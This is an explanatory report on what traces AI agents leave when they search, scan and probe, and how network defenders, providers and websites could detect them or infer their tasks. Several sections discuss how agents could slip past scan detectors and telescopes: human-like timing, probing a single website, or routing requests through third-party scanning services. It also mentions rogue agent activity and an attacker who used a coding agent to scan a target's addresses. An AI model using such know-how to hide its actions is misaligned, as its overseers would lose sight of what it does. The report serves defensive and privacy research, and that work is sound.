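# How AI agents reveal themselves when they search, scan and probe

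## What does an AI agent give away when it looks for information?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a search engine or a command line. Much of an agent's work is finding things out, which it usually does by taking actions such as sending a search query, opening a web page, or trying an address to see whether a server responds. These actions pass through other people's machines, and each can leave a trace, meaning any record it leaves with someone other than the agent.

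The traces an agent leaves matter to people with opposed interests. A website's owner may want to know that an agent is testing the site for weaknesses. A company whose agent does confidential work would prefer that nobody notice it, but whoever oversees the agent needs to know if it does something it should not.

### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as two names for the same thing, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. The distinction matters little for studying the traces an agent leaves, because an outsider sees the combined result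 of model and harness. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and chooses both.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

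Web research follows the same cycle. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) inspected the harness code and execution records of four agents with quite different designs and found what they call an observe-reason-act loop in all of them. A page the agent retrieves goes into the model's context and, together with the user's private information, determines the next request, so the order of the requests carries information. Suppose an agent reads in a company's annual report that a large loan falls due next year, and then searches for the lender. Someone who saw both steps would have a fair idea of what the agent was working on without seeing its instructions.

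### Passive and active sensing

Passive sensing means reading information that an agent already has or that arrives without a request, such as files on the operator's disk, incoming messages and facts the model learned in training. Active sensing means sending something out, such as a query or a request to load a page or connect to a server. Probing is active sensing meant to find out how a system responds.

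Radar shows the price of active sensing in its simplest form. A radar transmits a pulse with power P, which its antenna concentrates by a factor G. As the pulse travels it spreads out, and USAFA ECE's *Lesson 34*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, gives the power crossing each square metre at distance R as

PG / (4πR²).

The target reflects some of this, in proportion to its radar cross-section σ, and the reflection spreads out again on the way home. The echo arriving back at the radar therefore has a power per square metre of

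PGσ / ((4π)²R⁴).

A target can often detect a radar before the radar detects it, because the pulse is stronger when it reaches the target than its echo is when it gets back to the radar. Doubling the distance cuts the power reaching the target to a quarter and the power returning to the radar to a sixteenth.

*Interception of LPI Radar Signals* (Lee, 1991), a Canadian defence research note, compares the distance at which a radar can detect a target with the distance at which a listener can detect the radar. The first grows with the fourth root of the radar's transmitted power, and the second grows with the square root. Doubling the radar's range without changing the pulse length therefore requires sixteen times the power, which lets a listener detect the radar from four times as far away.

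The listener's advantage is limited because a listener has to search a wide band of frequencies for pulses of unknown form, while a radar can match its filter to its own pulse. Lee concluded that a radar using long, weak, coded pulses could go undetected by the receivers of the time, most easily at close range.

Only part of this carries over to computer networks. A web request still reaches the server before any answer comes back, and the server can log a request that it then refuses, so an agent may leave a trace and learn next to nothing. The listener's difficulty carries over too, since a busy site has to pick out one agent's requests from a great many others. But web requests do not fade with distance, so the fourth-power law does not apply to search queries.

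Reading can also be passive with respect to one observer but not another. When Codex opens a file on the user's machine, the harness puts the contents into its next request to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, reading a confidential memo sends the memo to the provider, but sends nothing to the company the memo is about. Bolin notes that an operator can point the harness at any service with the same interface, including one the operator runs.

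### Who can observe a takeover study

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to buy a smaller, publicly listed rival, and it gives the question to an agent. This is a realistic assignment, since Anthropic mentions due diligence for an acquisition as work for research agents. The harness runs on a company laptop and calls a model on an outside provider's servers. The agent reads an internal memo that states the highest acceptable price. It then searches the web, downloads the rival's regulatory filings and opens the investor pages on the rival's website. One page fails to load, so the agent asks a public scanning service to open it.

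| Observer | What it can record | What it cannot see from its position |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The question, every tool call and result, the final report | Any reasoning that the model provider withholds |
| Model provider | The question, the memo, every result that the harness returns to the model | Files that the harness never passes to the model |
| Network provider | Names of the sites, order and timing of the visits, amounts of data | Search terms, exact pages, page contents, the memo |
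| Search engine | The wording and time of each query, the network address it came from | The memo, and pages that the agent opens directly |
| Each visited site | Pages requested, their number, order and timing, the sender's network address | The question, and visits to other sites |
| Scanning service | The page address submitted, the site's response, a screenshot | The question, and the rest of the research |

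In principle, the operator has the fullest view. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its tool calls, intermediate results and reasoning. In practice, the reasoning may be missing. Codex, for example, receives the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can open.

The model provider is therefore very well placed to see what an agent is researching. Codex resends the whole conversation at each step until it grows too long, and then the harness replaces it with a condensed version. One late request can thus contain most of the study. For customers who choose zero data retention, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps their decryption key but not their data.

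The network provider sees only metadata, meaning facts about a communication other than its content, such as destination, time and size. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) explains that encryption hides the page and the search terms but usually leaves the site's name readable, either in the lookup that precedes a connection or in the handshake that opens it. The paper assumes that the user has no virtual private network or encrypted lookups. It also allows for delivery networks, which stand in front of many sites and mask some of the destinations, but the agents in the study visited 70 to 140 different domains for each question within a short time. For the imaginary manufacturer, these might include the rival's website, a patent register and several trade magazines. Jeong and colleagues list interest in mergers and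 acquisitions among the things a company's agents could expose this way.

Who can see an agent's browsing depends on where its tools run. If the browsing had taken place on the model provider's servers, the manufacturer's network provider would have seen little beyond a connection to the model provider. A firm that runs the whole agent on its own machines for secrecy keeps the model provider from seeing its activity, but then sends all the web traffic from its own premises. Where a search runs also matters. When Codex uses the web search that comes with OpenAI's interface, the search engine may receive the query from OpenAI rather than from the laptop.

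When an agent researches a rival company, the rival sees only the visits to its own site, but those show exactly which pages the agent opened. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) point out in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* that firms tend to monitor traffic to their investor pages, which gives a competitor a reason to read the same filings on a regulator's site.

The scanning service is the least obvious observer. According to *About urlquery.net*, urlquery.net opens each submitted address in its own isolated browser and stores the requests, the responses and a screenshot. The rival's log would then show the service's browser instead of the manufacturer's laptop. But anyone can view urlquery.net's public scans until it deletes them, and only private scans are limited to the person who submitted them. Services built for other purposes can also fetch pages for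 an agent and keep records of it. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) drew on records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive whose feature for saving pages on request had been used by agents to retrieve data.

### Presence, identity and purpose

A trace can reveal that an agent is present, which agent it is, and what it is trying to find out. An observer may learn any of these without the others. Attribution means working out which model, harness or operator is behind a trace, so it concerns only the agent's identity.

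The clearest evidence on takeovers comes from human readers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes company filings in a database called EDGAR, whose servers log every download. Bernard and colleagues matched the network addresses in the logs for 2004 to 2015 to the companies that owned them, checking past ownership to avoid crediting downloads to the wrong firm. This let them track what 579 companies read. Companies increasingly read a rival's filings before a merger, and this reading spiked around the announcement. When a company's reading of a rival's filings was one standard deviation higher, its odds of acquiring that rival in the following year were more than 50% higher.

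Although this signal is statistically strong, it is weak evidence in any single case. Very few pairs of competitors merge in a given year, so a merger remains unlikely even when its odds are 50% higher. A company that expected a bid whenever a competitor read its filings would nearly always be wrong. The researchers also could not identify every reader, because the SEC masks the last part of each IP address. They could name a reader only if one company owned the whole block of 256 addresses.

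A narrower search pattern can support a bolder inference, such as that the searcher was tipped off. *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (Ryan Flugum, Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes a study of hedge funds that buy into a company to press for changes. Such a fund had ten days to disclose its stake after passing 5% ownership. The study looked for other investment firms that downloaded the target's filings within those ten days, had not done so in the previous fifty, and showed this pattern in at least two campaigns by the same fund. In one case, with names and dates altered, a firm took a sudden interest in the target a day after the fund's last purchase and eight days before the disclosure. It had done much the same before another of that fund's campaigns two months earlier.

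The professors inferred who was reading, and what the reader probably knew, from download logs and public filings alone. Some of these matches could be coincidence, but trading data make that less likely as a general explanation. Where such a reader was present, turnover before the disclosure was higher by about 0.5% of the company's shares, and returns in the ten days afterwards were 2.5 to 2.9% higher. Even so, the later article, *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, uses more cautious wording than the blog post and describes investors as "appearing to have" nonpublic information.

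This kind of matching would not distinguish an employee from an agent. If the imaginary manufacturer's agent downloaded the filings through the company's own network, someone reading the log could trace the downloads to the manufacturer and suspect a bid without learning that software had read the filings.

Observers can also sometimes tell what a search is for without knowing who ran it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public catalogue of agent activity, includes an entry from October 2026 on searches through urlquery.net across five archives of historical newspapers. The purpose of the searches was fairly clear, and the entry describes them as a possible new agent task, but it adds, "Model and operator unknown."

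### From trace to understanding

Four things have to happen before anyone can learn from a trace. First, the trace has to exist, which it does as soon as a request reaches another party's machine, even if the machine holds it only long enough to answer. Second, someone has to record it in a form that outlasts the exchange. Third, a person or program has to flag it as worth attention, as network defenders' scan detectors do. Fourth, someone has to work out what produced it and why. Detection, meaning noticing from traces that an agent or an unwanted action is present, requires at least the third step.

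Under zero data retention, a request reaches the model provider but leaves no lasting copy of its contents. EDGAR's logs, by contrast, are a complete record of downloads, and a revealing entry looks like any other. No one could apply the professors' test for suspicious readers on the day of a download, because it relies on a disclosure that the hedge fund had not yet made. A later event may make sense of a record that its keeper cannot yet interpret. This complicates operational security, the practice of finding and limiting what one's ordinary actions reveal to an adversary. An operator can list the traces that its agent leaves but can hardly know which of them someone will later be able to interpret.

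The delay between an agent leaving a record and someone explaining it has already run to months. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents' use of the scanning service back to 6 March 2026 and found weaker signs of it from November 2025. They published their explanation of those records on 23 September.

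## How do network defenders recognise reconnaissance?

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before or during an intrusion. Defenders were looking for it long before AI agents existed, and they built their tests around the habits of human intruders and simple scripts.

### Reconnaissance as a stage of an attack

The best-known account of where reconnaissance fits into an attack comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, draws on intrusions that the company saw between 2004 and 2010 and describes an attack as a "kill chain" of seven phases. The intruder chooses and researches a target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), plants a lasting back door (installation), opens a channel to control it from outside (command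 and control) and finally pursues the goal of the attack, which is usually to steal data. The intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack.

Defenders often notice an intrusion late, after its earlier phases have succeeded, and then have to work backwards through their logs. Reconnaissance is useful evidence at that point because intruders tend to reuse tools and network addresses, so an address from one attempt may help defenders recognise the next. Catching reconnaissance as it happens is harder. Hutchins and colleagues list only one way to detect it, web analytics, which are a site's own statistics about its visitors. Yet their examples of reconnaissance include collecting email addresses from conference proceedings and mailing lists, which may be on websites that the target does not run.

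ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists eleven reconnaissance techniques. One of them, active scanning, sends traffic to the target's own machines. With most of the others, an attacker can learn a good deal without touching those machines, for instance by reading domain registers, public code or the published results of other people's scans.

Reconnaissance is often hard to detect. According to MITRE's ATT&CK page *Detection of Gather Victim Network Information* (2025), much information-gathering about networks has a "very high occurrence and associated false positive rate" (false positives are alerts raised by harmless activity), and some of it happens where the target cannot see it. MITRE suggests that defenders may do better to concentrate on later stages, such as the intruder's first entry. MITRE's *Active Scanning* (2020) adds that preventive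 controls do little against scanning, and recommends limiting what outsiders can find.

Still, scanning at least reaches the defender's network, and blocking it can delay a break-in. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automatically blocked scanners in the early 2000s. It reported that when the blocking failed, an attacker generally broke into one of its machines within hours, rather than days or weeks.

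### Counting failed connections

A port scan tries many addresses, or many services on one machine, to see which answer. Early detectors counted how many addresses an outside source contacted within a fixed time. These detectors missed slow scanners and raised alerts about busy but harmless visitors, such as search engine crawlers.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, found that failed connections were a better signal, using logs from Berkeley Lab and a smaller research institute, ICSI. Harmless visitors mostly connect to servers that exist, because they follow a link or use a domain name. A scanner does not know which addresses are in use, and at Berkeley Lab fewer than one in twenty were, so most of its attempts fail.

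Their test, called Threshold Random Walk, keeps one number for each outside source. This number, the likelihood ratio, is

Λ = P(outcomes so far, if the source is a scanner) / P(outcomes so far, if it is harmless).

The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each time the source tries a local address for the first time, the detector updates the ratio according to whether the connection succeeded. Suppose that harmless sources succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A failure is then four times as likely from a scanner (0.8) as from a harmless source (0.2), so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A success divides it by 4.

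The detector stops testing a source when the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold. If the defender wants to catch 99% of scanners and accepts false alerts on 1% of harmless sources, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Four straight failures take the ratio from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which passes 99 and raises an alert. Four straight successes take it to 1/256, which is below 1/99, so the detector classes the source as harmless. When the outcomes are mixed, each success cancels one failure, so the test continues until one kind outnumbers the other by four.

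The upper threshold follows from an argument by the statistician Abraham Wald. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless source to produce any given sequence of outcomes that ends in an alert, so it is at least 99 times as likely to trigger an alert overall. Since the detector cannot catch more than 100% of scanners, it can flag at most 1/99 of harmless sources, or about 1.01%.

The test is faster when scanners fail more often. For a scanner that fails 80% of the time, the approximation that Jung and colleagues use gives an average of 5.4 addresses. An exact count gives 6.6, because the approximation ignores the overshoot when the ratio jumps from 64 to 256. On the real logs, the test needed only about four addresses, since most scanners failed nearly every time.

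The researchers ran the test on a day of traffic from each site and compared the results with those of two existing programs. Bro, which both sites already used, flagged a source once it had tried 20 addresses, and Snort flagged one that contacted several addresses within a minute. The table gives the results for Berkeley Lab, leaving out worms and some other traffic that Bro did not check for scanning.

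| Detector | Scanners flagged | Correct alerts | Average addresses tried before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Random Walk | 780 of 813 | 780 of 810 | 4.1 |
| Bro | 121 of 813 | 121 of 121 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 91 of 813 | 91 of 148 | 14.1 |

These numbers make the new test look somewhat better than it is. Nobody knew which sources were scanners, so the researchers counted any source that Bro had flagged or whose attempts had failed at least 80% of the time. The second rule relies on the same property that the test uses, and the researchers admit that the argument is "nearly circular". Bro's alerts were all correct partly because every source it flagged was counted as a scanner. The speed comparison is more reliable, because it holds even for the 121 scanners that Bro caught by itself.

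The test at first flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless sources at Berkeley Lab. Three of them were only responding to connections that the lab's own machines had opened, and the table leaves these out. One was probably a mail program with an outdated address list. The other 29 were web crawlers and proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. A crawler really is scanning the site, as the paper remarks, and the test cannot determine why a source scans.

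Scan detection also depends on the network being protected. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that on many networks machines and services come and go. A harmless visitor may therefore fail to reach a server that worked yesterday, and that failure looks the same as a scanner's wrong guess.

### Watching unused addresses

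Defenders can also watch addresses that nobody uses. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose operator records whatever traffic arrives. Little or none of this traffic is legitimate. Most of it comes from scanners, worms and misconfigured machines, or is a side effect of attacks elsewhere.

The chance of spotting a scanner depends on how much of the internet the telescope covers. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, start from a source that picks its targets at random from the whole address space. If the telescope covers a fraction p of that space, each probe misses it with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one of n probes arrives is

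P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A telescope covering 1/256 of the addresses (about 16.8 million) has a probability of about 98% of receiving at least one of 1,000 random probes. With only 10 probes, the probability is below 4%. If a source sends ten probes a second, the first one reaches this telescope after 26 seconds on average. For a telescope covering 1/65,536 of the addresses, the average is almost two hours.

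A single packet is also not enough to recognise a scan. The large telescope would receive about four of those 1,000 probes on average, and a stray packet can come from a simple fault. Moore and colleagues therefore suggest that an observer may need to wait for several packets from the same source. Some telescope operators also answer the probes with honeypots, decoy systems that let them watch what a visitor does next.

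Large blocks of unused addresses have become harder to keep. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025) describes the telescope at the University of California, San Diego, as two blocks totalling about 1/341 of the address space. By the same formula, that telescope would receive at least one of 1,000 random probes about 95% of the time, so the loss in detection is modest.

The assumption that targets are random is less reliable. *Merit Network Telescope* cites an analysis in which 91% of port scanners went through addresses in sequence. A source that scans the entire internet this way will eventually reach the telescope, but one that scans only a single company's addresses never will, however many probes it sends, because the telescope lies outside that range.

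IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, nearly rules out random scanning. It has 2¹²⁸ possible addresses, compared with 2³² in the older system, and *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) explains that trying them all is infeasible. Scanners need hints about where to look. Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues monitored four IPv6 telescopes for eleven months and periodically changed the public route announcements for one of them (*A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP Signals*, 2025). New announcements quickly attracted scanners, while quiet parts of larger blocks went unnoticed. Operators therefore have to announce an IPv6 telescope's addresses, and the telescope records a sample of the scanners that follow such announcements.

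### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector that flags 99% of scanners and only 1% of harmless sources can still produce mostly false alerts if scanners are rare. If one source in 10,000 is a scanner, a million sources include 100 scanners and 999,900 harmless ones. The detector raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are correct.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the problem with the same numbers in a medical test. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which is how common the thing is to begin with. In symbols, with S for scanner and A for alert,

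P(S | A) = P(S) P(A | S) / [P(S) P(A | S) + P(not S) P(A | not S)].

Cutting false alerts would raise the share of correct alerts far more than catching the last 1% of scanners, which would barely change it. If the detector flagged only one in 10,000 harmless sources, about half of its alerts would be correct.

Axelsson then applied the formula to an imaginary office network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The inputs were assumptions that seemed reasonable at the time, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values. Axelsson found no experiments on how operators respond to alarms in computer security, so the paper drew on research on operators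 of power stations and paper mills. It concluded that most people would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

With worms and similar traffic included, more than 99% of the alerts from Threshold Random Walk at Berkeley Lab were correct, even though it wrongly flagged slightly more than 1% of harmless sources. The alerts were this accurate because scanners were common. Among sources that tried at least four addresses, about five in six were scanners or worms.

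The base-rate problem returns when a defender wants to find the one intruder with a particular interest in a site, or the one AI agent, among all the scanners. The test flagged nearly 14,000 sources at Berkeley Lab in one day, presumably almost all of them worms. The lab's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day, so someone would have had to decide which scanners mattered. The test could correctly flag the intruder or agent, and the defender could still miss it among the other alerts.

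### Do AI agents scan like scripts?

Threshold Random Walk assumes that scanners fail often and that all of one scanner's attempts come from the same address. Telescopes work only if scanners choose targets without regard to where the telescope is. These assumptions were sensible for the worms and scripted scanners of 2004. Research from 2025 and 2026 offers evidence on whether each one holds for AI agents. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the research measured how agents and scanners choose their targets, not how often these methods detect them.

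An agent is most likely to produce many failed connections when it runs a conventional scanner. Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, built a harness in which a language model directs Nmap, a standard scanning program. The harness first sweeps the whole assigned range for running machines, then looks for open ports. On a range as empty as Berkeley Lab's, a source trying addresses at random would fail on all of its first four attempts more than 80% of the time, and a sweep should fail about as often. However, Threshold Random Walk was developed using only logs of ordinary connections, so a detector would also have to count unanswered pings as failures.

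After the sweep, the traffic depends on how the harness uses the model. In simulated networks of 1,000 machines, agents that chose one machine at a time found at most 5.4% of the open ports within ten minutes, while those that gave the scanner large batches found 83% to 100%. So on large networks, batching works best, and it also produces traffic much like an ordinary scan's. The simulation used measurements from a 30-node test network and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Örsdemir and colleagues assumed the figures for a frontier model.

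The small model also repeated earlier work in 19 of the 38 actions it proposed on the test network, and only 3 of the 38 were useful. These repeats leave extra log entries, but Threshold Random Walk counts only the first attempt at each address. A rule that counts repeated requests might detect such an agent better. The assumed frontier model repeated itself only 10% of the time, so this clue may become less useful as models improve.

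Other agents do research before they scan. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes one system that consults search engines' current data on internet-connected machines and adjusts its scanning to match. Two others, RapidPen and VulnBot, use stored descriptions of systems and past vulnerabilities to decide what to scan first. An agent that already knows which machines exist should make fewer failed connections than one that guesses, which would weaken the main signal that Threshold Random Walk uses. The survey gives no failure rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

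MITRE's *Active Scanning: Scanning IP Blocks* (2020, updated in 2026) records a campaign in which the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan address ranges that belonged to the target organisation, rather than random addresses. A network telescope elsewhere on the internet would have received none of those probes. The target itself could have seen them, and a sweep of its ranges might well have produced the failed connections that Threshold Random Walk counts. Human attackers also scan the ranges of organisations they have chosen, so the agent's behaviour was not new in this respect.

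Even before AI agents, defenders could not always rely on a scanner keeping the same source address. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* groups sources by address block because some scanners vary their address within a block. This can bring a scanner's traffic together, but it can also group the scanner with harmless neighbours. Agents complicate identification further when they send requests through other people's services, as some did with urlquery.net.

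*Signals in the Noise* (2026) consulted three experts in cybersecurity and AI safety, who all doubted that machine-like timing could reliably distinguish autonomous AI activity. One reason was that an agent with no deadline might split a large task into steps whose timing looks human, without meaning to deceive anyone. The study didn't measure this, but the experts' opinion is consistent with the failure of older detectors that relied on speed and missed slow scans.

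Agents are not necessarily discreet by default. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) gave eight models simulated security-testing tasks without encouraging or discouraging stealth. In 24.5% of 771 runs, the agent completed the task but failed a check for discretion. A panel of three language models judged this from the complete record of the agent's actions, which a network defender would not have. The result is therefore better evidence that agents leave conspicuous traces than that existing detectors would notice them.

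A bigger difficulty is that these network tests can miss agents that work through the web. Threshold Random Walk is designed to detect a source that tries many addresses on one network. An agent that requests hundreds of pages from a single website, looking for a weakness, may contact only one address, and the connection succeeds. The test would then record one success and never reach a decision. The evidence of such probing is in the website's own log.

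## Can an observer work out what an agent was asked to do?

Researchers have tested how much three observers could work out about an agent's task without being able to read the prompt, which is the user's instruction to the agent. The observers were a network provider that sees which sites the agent contacts, an eavesdropper on the encrypted connection between a user and an agent in the cloud, and a website that sees which of its own pages the agent opens.

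### Guessing the prompt from a list of sites

Jeong and colleagues studied what a network provider could infer about agents that run on the user's own machine. They gave the agents questions from public search-engine test sets and listed the domains the agent visited for each question. They then showed the language model GPT-4o five of these lists with their questions, followed by a new list, and had it guess the missing question. One of the five examples pairs a few roofing and architecture sites with a question about silicone roof coating.

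The researchers compared the guess with the original question by meaning rather than wording, because differently worded questions can send an agent to the same sites. They had GPT-4 break both questions down into a goal, a type of source and a subject, such as "compare", "visa process" and "Italy". GPT-4 then graded, from 0 to 1, whether the questions had the same goal, called for the same type of source and had matching subjects, and whether any difference in detail (Italy instead of Rome, say) was small enough to ignore. The paper calls these four grades OBELS.

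The paper's main result is that its method recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts. That figure comes from the grades for goal and type of source, which averaged 0.77 and 0.735 on 20 test questions. These grades measure how similar the observer's guess was to the prompt, not how much of the prompt the observer recovered. The grade for subject was only 0.52, and 0.5 on the paper's scale means "somewhat related". GPT-4, which did the grading, was also told to be generous with partial matches. A simpler grader, which judged only whether the guess described the same task, gave an average of 0.415, barely above the range that its instructions describe as "only loosely connected".

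A network provider can therefore often tell what kind of task an agent has and in what field, but is less likely to identify the exact subject. The subject of the earlier takeover study might be easier to infer than most, because a company's domain usually contains its name. The provider would still have to work out which of several companies on the list was the target.

The headline scores come from one set of questions and from GPT Researcher, the most revealing of the three locally run agents. The grade for goal fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 with two other agents, and was 0.585 with GPT Researcher on a different set of questions. GPT Researcher's lists came from its own log of the pages it had opened. A real network provider would also see requests to advertisers and trackers, as the researchers did with one of the lower-scoring agents, and would have to filter them out.

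However, the method works with surprisingly little of the trace. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test after hiding part of each list, as delivery networks might.

| Share of domains visible | Goal | Type of source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.735 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.70 | 0.515 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.41 | 0.275 |

GPT Researcher visited about 70 domains per question on this set, so an observer who sees 40% of them has about 28, many probably about the same topic. At 2%, the observer has one or two domains, and the guess still scores 0.41 for type of source. This suggests that even a vague guess earns a fair amount of credit under this grading.

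Adding visit times brought no consistent improvement, but seeing full page addresses raised the simpler grader's score from 0.415 to 0.60. Encryption hides those addresses, so it protects part of the prompt.

All of this assumes, as the study does, that the network provider can read the names of the sites. A virtual private network (VPN) sends the agent's traffic to the VPN company through one encrypted connection, which is all the network provider sees. The VPN company can see the destinations instead, and Jeong and colleagues include VPN providers among their possible observers. Encrypting only the DNS lookup protects less, because the handshake can still reveal the site's name.

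The researchers also tried to profile users over time. They used synthetic personas, each with 32 traits such as age, religion and occupation. GPT-4o wrote 21 to 35 questions for each persona, spread over seven sessions, and a model then guessed the traits from the domains an agent visited. For most personas, 12 to 14 guesses scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth, and the most for any persona was 19. With only three sessions, the usual number was 6 to 10.

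These results probably overstate what a provider could learn about a real person. GPT-4o wrote the questions to reveal five of each persona's traits, whereas real users do not set out to reveal theirs. Some traits are also easy to guess without any trace. The two highest-scoring traits were health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), and most adults in the United States have insurance and have never served in the military.

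A search engine can work out an agent's task more easily than a network provider can, because it receives the words of each query. *MosaicLeaks* (Laradji, Taslakian and Pardinas, 2026) tested how much queries reveal, using 1,001 research tasks that required both private company documents and the public web. A language model that saw only the agent's outgoing queries tried to infer the aim of the research, the answers to private questions, and facts from the documents. Agents built on a range of models frequently leaked all three. Queries that look harmless individually can reveal private information when combined, which the paper calls the mosaic effect. Training a model only to do better at the research tasks made the leakage worse.

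### Eavesdropping on a cloud agent

When an agent browses from its provider's servers, an eavesdropper near the user, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi, cannot see which sites the agent visits. But the eavesdropper can still see the size, timing and direction of each packet on the user's encrypted connection to the agent.

Earlier attacks on chatbots reconstructed text from packet sizes. Services sent each piece of a word as soon as the model produced it, so a longer piece made a larger packet. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers now pad their packets and send text in batches, which has made these attacks ineffective.

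Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, looked instead at the overall pattern of a conversation. An agent that makes pictures, for example, tends to produce some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. Such features can combine into a fingerprint that identifies the software.

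The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people have customised with their own instructions, files and tools. For each GPT, they prepared 150 prompts designed to trigger its main function, and they collected 7,311 usable recordings of the traffic in total. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slots and counted the packets and bytes travelling each way in every slot. They then trained a neural network to identify which GPT had produced the traffic in a recording.

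They measured success with the F1 score, which combines two ways of being right. For a given GPT, precision (P) is the share of recordings labelled as that GPT that really came from it. Recall (R) is the share of that GPT's recordings that the network labelled correctly. F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot score well by labelling everything as the same GPT.

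The average F1 across the 50 GPTs was 0.866. It fell only to 0.848 when the researchers added recordings of GPTs that the eavesdropper was not trying to identify. Both scores use all the traffic from the user's browser during the conversation, including requests to other sites. With only the traffic between the user and OpenAI, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. The network could also recognise the type of activity, such as making an image or calling an outside service. The paper reports the F1 for this as 0.924 in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix.

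This method identifies the agent but not the prompt. The agent's identity can itself be sensitive, since someone who keeps opening a medical diagnosis agent may well be ill or work in medicine. But identifying an agent that handles many kinds of work reveals less, and the network most often confused general-purpose agents that mainly produced text. If the imaginary manufacturer used a general research agent in the cloud, an eavesdropper might recognise the product but learn nothing about the rival.

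The test conditions also favoured the eavesdropper. The researchers assumed that the user dealt with one agent at a time and did nothing else online. They discarded short text-only conversations and designed the prompts to bring out each GPT's distinctive features. *SkillWatermark* makes the related criticism that a classifier like this depends on having seen similar prompts in training, whereas users' prompts vary without limit.

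Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer people's jobs from the agents they use. The method ranks about a dozen broad job categories, and a result counts as correct if the right category is in the top three. The method succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the success rate was 69.1%.

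The result for real people is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked participants which agents they would use at work, rather than recording their traffic, and then added errors to imitate imperfect identification. Also, 33 of the 49 participants were in the three most common job categories, so always naming those three would have been right for 67% of them. The method did not know how common each category was, and its first choice was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager". A person's choice of agents therefore does carry some information about their job, but less than the top-three score suggests.

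### Learning from what the agent opens

A website's operator knows what the site offered an agent and what the agent chose. Suppose the rival's site offers four sets of documents, on the company's debts, patents, staff and products, and the manufacturer's agent opens the one on debts. The request contains no private information, but the site's operator now knows that the visitor is interested in how the rival is financed.

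One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can pick out one option from four, by narrowing four to two and then two to one. A choice among four equally likely options can therefore carry two bits. In general, a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Five choices, each among four options, could in principle distinguish 4⁵ = 1,024 different tasks.

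In practice a choice carries less, because agents do not always open the option that fits their task. Liang and colleagues tested this with four options, one of which matched what the agent was looking for. When the agent made a choice, an observer who took it at face value identified the right option 93.8% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the other options, the information in one choice is

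I = log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1),

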